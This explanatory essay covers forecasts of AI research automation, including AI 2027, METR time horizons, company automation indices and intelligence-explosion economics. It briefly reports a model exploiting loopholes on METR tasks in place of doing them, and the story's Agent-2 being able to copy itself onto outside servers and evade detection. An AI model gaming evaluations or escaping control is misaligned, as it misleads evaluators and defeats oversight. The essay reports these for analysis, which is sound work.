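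Some early evidence suggests that models' research taste is improving. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared its models' choices of the next step in research sessions with those its staff had made. According to the news site gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a fairly small part of research taste, because someone has already picked the problem and begun work on it. Anthropic still considered people better at choosing problems and knowing when to abandon an approach.

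### Who does the work and who decides

To measure how far this has gone, researchers first need a list of what AI researchers do. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has listed more than sixty tasks. According to Envisioning, they fall into six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. Epoch based the ratings on its own judgement and calls the list a first attempt.

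Anthropic used this scale in September 2026 for an index of its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated how much of the work Claude was doing. At level 3, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, Claude does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

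The jump from under 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how much Claude improved in those six months. The index counts work that reaches level 4, so if many tasks sat just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them all over it together. This makes the curve risky to extend, although *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) does so as one of several methods, and gets an SAR in late 2027. The percentage also doesn't show which tasks Claude leads. Claude could lead a quarter of all the work by doing most of the building and running while people make every important decision.

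Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two problems that Anthropic acknowledges. Companies have no standard method for measuring how much of their R&D work AI leads, and Anthropic used AI to rate work that AI had done. If Claude overestimates its own contribution, the 26% figure will be too high. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the broader complaint that nearly all evidence on the subject is what companies choose to publish.

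The empty top level is also no reason for comfort, because AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's best researchers are still contributing in June 2027, when the multiplier is already 10.

OpenAI describes its progress by the research job its systems can do. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

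Models are already very good at repeating research that people have designed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets a published paper's code and data and must rerun everything and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved the test. Rerunning a finished study takes engineering skill but little research taste, so a high score is not evidence that a model could have designed the study.

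Lifland and colleagues estimate AI's research taste indirectly. They took their forecasting model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress as much as METR estimated for Anthropic in late 2026. In the typical remaining history, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September. But this estimate is inferred from a speed of progress that their model had not predicted. The inference depends on how the model connects taste to speed, which may be wrong.

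*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that don't depend on benchmarks or on a company's opinion of its own model. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers. But it would also rise if companies bought more chips for bigger training runs, so it would need to be read alongside other measures.

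### When abilities arrive unevenly

It is hard to place a real model on the scale from Agent-0 to Agent-5. In the story, the agents' skills improve more or less together. In reality, skills improve at different speeds, depending largely on how easy they are to practise. A model can learn hacking by trial and error because an attacker either gets into a server or doesn't. Good judgement about research takes far longer to confirm. A single model can therefore be close to Agent-4 at hacking and to Agent-1 at research judgement.

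Kokotajlo's team was aware of this and gave Agent-2 uneven abilities. It hacks almost as well as the best humans and could perhaps copy itself onto other companies' servers and avoid detection. In research taste, though, it only matches OpenBrain's 25th-percentile scientist. The evidence from real companies is just as mixed. Anthropic's staff, who direct and supervise large numbers of agents, work much like the researchers in the story who each manage a team of Agent-2s. OpenAI's intern, which needs people to define its tasks, is more like Agent-1. So there may be no good way to say which agent the world has reached.

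A model could become dangerous before it gains the research skills that accompany those dangers in the story. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house partly because of what it could do if it escaped. A real company that tracked only progress in automated research could release a model that hacks as well as Agent-2 without realizing it.

Uneven skills delay some milestones more than others. AC and SAR are defined by what whole workforces produce, so an AI with gaps can still qualify if it is fast and cheap enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, for example, that brilliant coding can partly make up for mediocre taste. TED-AI and ASI require top performance at virtually every task, so their arrival depends on the skills that develop slowest. If some skills lag far behind, years could pass between an AI that runs a company's research and one that outperforms experts at virtually everything else.

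In the story, OpenBrain closes such gaps by having Agent-3 build training exercises for whatever it does badly. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 55% chance that the first superhuman coder's main obstacle is a lack of research exercises, in which case fast, cheap coding would help a great deal. But they give a 30% chance that the obstacle is scientific, in which case an AI could write any exercise its developers asked for and still not learn research taste from it.

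## Forecasting when AI can take over coding

The later agents in the sequence can't appear until AI takes over the coding at a leading company, so every later date depends on when that happens. *AI 2027* bases its estimate on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which had been rising steadily for years, and on how long those tasks would have to get before AI could take over.

### What a time horizon measures

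METR collects software and research tasks that take from seconds to many hours, and times skilled people doing them. It then gives an AI model the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%.

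A standard curve of this kind is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. At 80% success, (t/h)ᵇ equals ¼, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and a sixteenth if b is 0.5. A model can therefore have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable at much shorter tasks.

A three-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works on them. In *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement behind the dates in *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated that models were about five times as fast as people on METR's tasks. A model with a three-hour horizon also can't do everything a person can do in three hours, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which much real work lacks.

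### From a horizon to a date

The simplest forecast needs the current horizon, the time it takes to double, the horizon that full automation would require, and an assumption about whether the doublings will get faster. Suppose the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, as it was for the best model in May 2026, and automating coding requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one work-year. The horizon then has to grow 645-fold, which takes about 9.3 doublings (log₂ 645). At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months, until June 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 25 months, until June 2028.

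| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 5.7 | 23 months | 18 months |
| One work-year | 9.3 | 37 months | 25 months |
| 10 work-years | 12.7 | 51 months | 29 months |
| 100 work-years | 16.0 | 64 months | 33 months |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 40 months |

If the doubling time stays constant, every tenfold increase in the required time horizon adds about 13 months to the forecast. If doubling times shorten, each tenfold increase adds less time than the one before, and even an infinite horizon arrives after 40 months, so the forecast depends little on what horizon is required.

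Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in March 2025. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the faster rate was based on only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI must be able to complete to qualify as a superhuman coder (SC). Jurkovic's median was a month and a half, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if METR used realistic work and timed the best engineers. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it times are not always top experts.

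Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking the same time, 45% that each would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Both forecasters added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than the ones they've released. The simulation also included speedups from AI assistance along the way. Its median date was 2027 for both forecasters.

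In their second method, they estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then added the time needed to cross the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median estimates included 18 months to reach month-long tasks, 3 to handle large codebases, 6 to work without ready-made tests and 6.9 to become fast and cheap. The resulting median forecasts were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for the professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

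Lifland's final median forecast was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. These dates are not the output of either method, because they also allow for politics, the economy and errors in the simulations.

### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the supplement and its code. Much of it concerned the shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028 whether AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. Lifland and Jurkovic had given this curve a 40–45% probability and treated the 10% as certain.

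*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that how easy it is to double the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a much shorter horizon should therefore start with a longer doubling time, which would move the curve to a later date. This answers the objection about the billionth of a second, but doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

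They gave two arguments that the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. The first is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms), the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. The second is that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks takes new specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the general skills the AI already has.

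Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish when the curve starts to bend. Lifland expected substantial bending somewhere between horizons of weeks and months, far beyond anything METR had measured. He also thought their formula bent too sharply at short horizons. They kept it because they found no better formula that was as simple, and they lowered the typical shortening from 10% to 8% in their next forecasting model.

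titotal also ran the simulation backwards and found that it matched the past badly. It implied that in earlier years AI had slowed research down, with a research progress multiplier below 1. Most of the problem was a bug. Between a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 for a superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of the two as the halfway value, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains above 1 (0.1 and 7.5) and add 1 back, which gives 1.87. The bug exaggerated how much AI would help before it could code on its own, and fixing it moved the median back by about nine months. The backward fit also improved, though the team admitted this was lucky, because they hadn't checked it before publishing.

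The second method had a different weakness, because it included a curve that made it look more data-driven than it was. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted the curve to RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would reach the top level in 2026, but the simulation didn't use it. Instead, the simulation drew dates from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, which the supplement lists. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

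Even without bugs, METR's data could not have shown which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to it about equally well, but one reaches an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. The team agreed that many curves fit, but replied that a rough model is still better than intuition alone.

The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the problems the two had raised, along with a few the team had found, moved the time-horizon method's median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team said 2027 remained a serious possibility. The median moved by more than two years largely because of changes to the simulation, and hardly at all because of new developments in AI.

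### Later, then earlier again

In December 2025, the AI Futures Model replaced both methods. It still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time. It also simulates a company's supply of chips, researchers and experiments. With Lifland's median settings, and assuming that successive doublings of the time horizon get shorter, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

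About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can take over coding. The old simulation left out the growing difficulty of finding software improvements, and it overestimated the help from early systems. Another year came from slower expected growth in chips and staff, and another from counting the computing power that experiments need. The fifth came from revised estimates for the time-horizon trend and other inputs. Only about seven months of the change came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the team had expected.

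The new model's forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, an automated coder (AC) arrived in 2029 if doublings got easier and in 2034 if they stayed constant at the long-run pace. Constant doublings at the faster pace seen since 2024, about four months each, gave 2030, which narrowed the gap from five years to about one.

METR's new measurements soon supported the recent trend. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecasts earlier because METR's revisions had made the trend steeper and new models such as Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the fast pace. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

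Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new doubling rate. It rested on his judgement of what a horizon means in practice, which METR's data could neither confirm nor refute.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
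| April 2025 | SC | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |

An AC is easier to achieve than an SC, so Lifland's move from 2030 to 2032 understates how much slower he now expected progress to be. By August his forecast was back to about 2030, but for the easier milestone.

### Where the measure runs out

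By then the team had also become less willing to rely on time horizons. METR's set of tasks contains few that take people more than 16 hours, so there is little data to support the curve beyond that length. A forecast that needs a horizon of a work-year therefore extends the trend to tasks over 100 times as long as those METR can measure well. Adding longer tasks is expensive, because METR has to pay skilled people to spend weeks or months on each one. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have to give up measuring horizons by 2027, just when it would be most useful to know whether they were accelerating.

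The people METR times also tend to be more skilled on the longer tasks, which makes those tasks look shorter than they would if the same people did all the tasks. And a model can get better at some tasks and still end up with a lower time horizon, because the improvement changes the slope of the whole curve.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR got three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored attempts in which the model exploited a loophole instead of doing the task. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may hide an ability to do the task honestly, and leaving them out changes which tasks the curve is fitted to.

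Success on METR's tasks may also become a weaker guide to how well AI does ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that real projects are messier and that AI can handle only much shorter ones. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. This seriously challenges any forecast that assumes AI improves at benchmark tasks and real tasks at similar rates. But the OpenAI trend covers only a few months at one company, and Naam's comparison left out most of what was happening at Anthropic, which had published less detailed data.

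### Uplift and revenue

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when an AC will arrive. They preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's engineers write software with AI. An AC should correspond to some large uplift, and forecasters can estimate that uplift with more confidence than the time horizon an AC would need.

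In the simplest version of the forecast, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so the forecast date for the AC is May 2028.

The current uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, the forecast for the AC is October 2029 if the current uplift is 1.1 and September 2027 if it is 4. The doubling time is no more certain, since Kokotajlo based it partly on the same staff surveys and partly on colleagues' impressions.

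The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. So far, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an AC. Revenue is easy to count, but it is a less direct guide to coding ability than uplift, and it also rises when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or earns more on each sale.

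Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue. He took this as a reason for more confidence, pointing out that he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is encouraging, but the three results are not independent, because one person chose all the inputs and one forecasting model processed them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own inputs.

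| August 2026 forecast for an AC | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three roughly agree on how soon an AC could arrive, but differ by decades on how long it might take. The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the team had been vague about whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing development.

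### The November 2026 forecast

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's findings that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the estimated chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the fastest progress of the three.

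On 10 November, all the forecasters said that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. They used several rough methods to help form these views.

| Method | When an SAR arrives |
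|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
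| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The range for research taste depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For research uplift, the July date is based on the assumption that AI provided no meaningful speed-up a year earlier, and the December date on the assumption that staff reports are accurate. Several of the methods ignore the extra acceleration from further automation, which could make their dates too late. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the dates based on their reports too early.

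February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table, because a surprise that large also gives reason to doubt the model behind the simulations. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the speed-up in May 2026 to be only 1.2-fold, the predicted date moved later.

The other methods make 2027 look plausible without depending on those simulations, but most draw on the same few measurements of one company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary. Outside forecasters can check the extrapolations but not all of the data behind them.

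### What other forecasters expect

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought some of the sudden changes of mind were overdue, because AI companies had been describing much the same acceleration for months.

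Larger groups of forecasters have given much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. Its definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among the forecasters with strong records.

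In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker milestone requires a single system to pass tests that include a conversation test, school mathematics and a video game. The stronger one also requires robotics, so better software alone wouldn't be enough.

TED-AI is a fairer comparison with the institute's AGI than an SAR, which only has to be good at AI research. Even so, the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, two decades before the panel's median for a similar milestone. The gap could also exist partly because the panel answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic appeared, and because the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

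## How automated research is supposed to speed itself up

In *AI 2027*, the feedback loop of AI improving AI research takes OpenBrain from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. In their takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the time between milestones. They first asked how many years human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips, then divided that time by the research progress multiplier, which rises as the AI improves.

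### From human years to months

| Step | Human-only years: median (80% range) | Multiplier, start to end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The three medians add up to 118 years of human work. If the multiplier stayed at 5, that work would take about 24 years. The supplement's median for the whole progression is about one year, so the forecast depends much more on the multiplier rising than on the first boost from automated coding.

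The step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one (SIAR) requires 19 years of human work. At a constant multiplier of 25, that would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. But the multiplier rises tenfold during the step, and a footnote adds only that the simulation interpolates "exponentially". If the multiplier grows exponentially with the share of the work completed, the step takes (19/25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 = 0.30 years, or 3.6 months. If it grows exponentially with calendar time, the step takes 2.3 months. The published median of 0.3 years fits the first rule. The last step in the table confirms this, since the first rule gives exactly the published 0.16 years and the second gives 0.11.

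Under the same rule, the 80% range of 2.3 to 380 human-only years becomes 13 days to 5.9 years. The supplement gives the converted range as 0.04 to 56 years, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6, because the summary table puts the late end of the range for a SIAR at 2034. Someone who accepts every multiplier could still expect this step to take anywhere from about two weeks to six years.

The range is so wide because the calculation magnifies the uncertainty in a single guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI labour more valuable by the same factor. They put the total at 10 years of research, at 2025 levels of effort, when AI first matches OpenBrain's median researcher. They guessed that humans would need another five years to get from there to an SAR, which makes the total 1.5 times as large. The gap from SAR to SIAR is by definition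 twice as large, so the total has to grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years to about 34 (15 × 1.5²), which takes 19 more years. If the first gap took one year instead of five, the second would take 2.3 years, and if the first took 25, the second would take nearly 400.

The simulation also left out uncertainty about the multipliers. One of the methods behind the SAR's multiplier of 25 gave a range of 8 to 139. If the multiplier started at 8 and still rose tenfold, the step would take 11 months instead of 3.6. Three of the FutureSearch forecasters thought humans would need only 11.5 years for this step but still expected it to take a full year with AI, so they evidently expected much less help from the AI.

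### What the multipliers rest on

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because people would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and choose what to try next. They estimate that most of the gain would come from using chips better. A company could put all its chips on its most valuable project, because they would no longer sit idle while someone writes code (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2), and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They subtracted a little because copies of one model share blind spots. This gave an overall speedup of 5.8 times, which they lowered to 5.

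The same kind of list gave 417 for an SAR, which they rejected as too high. They conceded that this result also casts doubt on the 5, and relied on two other methods for the SAR.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate starts with a company whose staff all work 30 times faster on the same chips, so that each hour of work has a thirtieth of the computing power. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the computing power would cut their speed to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for researchers at leading AI companies, and from that worked out 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times 22% is a speedup of about 7 (their formula actually gives 26%, or a speedup of nearly 8). They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved it for lack of diversity, which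 gave a final speedup of 26.

The other method used an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would progress if a company had 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times faster. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because only about half of progress comes from software, and multiplied it by 2.5 to account for better workers, which gave a speedup of about 24 times.

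They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but both include the same factor of 2.5, from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The multipliers beyond the SAR also depend on that survey. The friends thought a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the best researcher's taste instead of the median researcher's. A SIAR is two jumps of that size above the best human, so its multiplier is about ten times the SAR's (3.25²). Nobody can check whether a jump is worth as much beyond the human range as within it.

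### When progress accelerates on its own

Economists describe the same loop with a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, measured by how much a company can do with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the research labour, human or AI. F combines the two into research effort. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for the waste when many people work in parallel. φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. When φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so the same effort yields smaller percentage improvements as A grows. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

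Without AI, L is the human staff, H. Once AI can do the researchers' job, L becomes H + A × I/c, where I is the computing power the company uses to run AI researchers and c is the computing power one AI researcher needed at the start. Doubling A halves the computing power each one needs, so the company can run twice as many on the same chips.

Progress accelerates on its own if doubling A more than doubles dA/dt while the company's chips and human staff stay the same. If dA/dt exactly doubles, each doubling of A takes as long as the last. If it less than doubles, each doubling takes longer than the last, and an intelligence explosion can't be sustained. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the first case self-sustaining acceleration and note that full automation doesn't guarantee it. A machine able to design better machines wouldn't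 necessarily set off an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find faster than the machines improve, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

With a fixed human staff, the condition is φ > 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1, and steady progress has needed more and more researchers. AI researchers make the condition easier to meet, and it becomes φ + λ > 1 if computing power for experiments never runs short.

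Forecasters often combine the two into a single number, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is roughly how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort. The condition is then r > 1. Suppose the first doubling takes three months, AI does all the research, and working in parallel wastes nothing (λ = 1). Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
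|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 7 months |
| 2 | 71% | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 19 months |
| 1 | 100% | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 119% | 74 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is about 4. Tom Davidson, who has published several models of AI takeoff, put r at 2 in 2022 and lowered it to 1.2 by early 2025. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, critics of the idea of a software explosion, think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. They expect any explosion to end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

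Part of this disagreement is about what counts as progress. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match an older result. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that better algorithms can also do things that older ones couldn't do with any amount of computing power, much as no amount of study would let a human chess champion match the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but they think he should raise it further.

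They may be right that efficiency misses something, but their r of 4 comes from the same guess of five years that produced the 19 years. They assumed that 1.5 times the total effort (0.6 doublings) would raise the multiplier from 5 to 25 (2.3 doublings), and 2.3/0.6 is about 4. If humans needed ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3.

r doesn't stay above 1 forever, because algorithms eventually approach some limit. In his 2023 report, Davidson gave a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate on its own after full automation. In the median case, this acceleration ended after effective compute had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He later gave a 50% chance that full automation would fit three years of normal progress into one. That would be a drastic change, but smaller than the 118 human years that Kokotajlo and Lifland fit into about the same time.

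### Whether a shortage of chips stops the loop

All the values of r above 1 depend on the assumption that research output grows in proportion to research labour. But if a million AI researchers share the chips that once served a thousand people, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments.

The simplest way to include the need for experiments is a Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), where F is research effort, K is experiments, L is labour and γ (gamma) is the weight of experiments. Doubling labour alone then less than doubles research effort, and progress accelerates only if φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.8. If research needs no experiments (γ = 0), the sum is 1.3 and progress accelerates. If experiments and labour matter equally (γ = 0.5), the sum is 0.9 and progress slows down.

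A Cobb-Douglas function still lets labour replace experiments without limit, just less and less efficiently. A more general function, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), adds σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is above 1, the inputs are good substitutes, and research labour can make up for a lack of chips. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding labour without chips can raise research effort only up to a fixed limit. The table shows how much research effort grows when a company adds labour but no chips, with γ at 0.5.

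| Increase in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is below 1, an explosion from software alone requires φ > 1. They find φ > 1 implausible because it implies that a fixed human staff would also have set off an explosion. Even when research effort has an upper limit, it can still grow substantially before reaching it. With γ at 0.5, research effort can at most double if σ is 0.5, but can rise up to 16-fold if σ is 0.8.

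Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee. On this basis they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers good substitutes and an explosion possible.

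They then repeated the estimate with a different measure of experiments. Realistic tests of new ideas take more computing power as models grow, so they counted how many experiments close to the size of the leading models a company could afford. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than the cost of researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them. The estimate for σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

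The data are too limited to show which of the two estimates is right. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, and the pay figures partly come from job postings and websites such as Glassdoor. Whitfill and Wu also lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run depends on this ratio, so that number never changes in their second estimate. A different but steady ratio would not distort the result, but they admit that if the ratio shifted over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The 2024 figure is also in doubt. Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though it may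 have defined the two categories differently.

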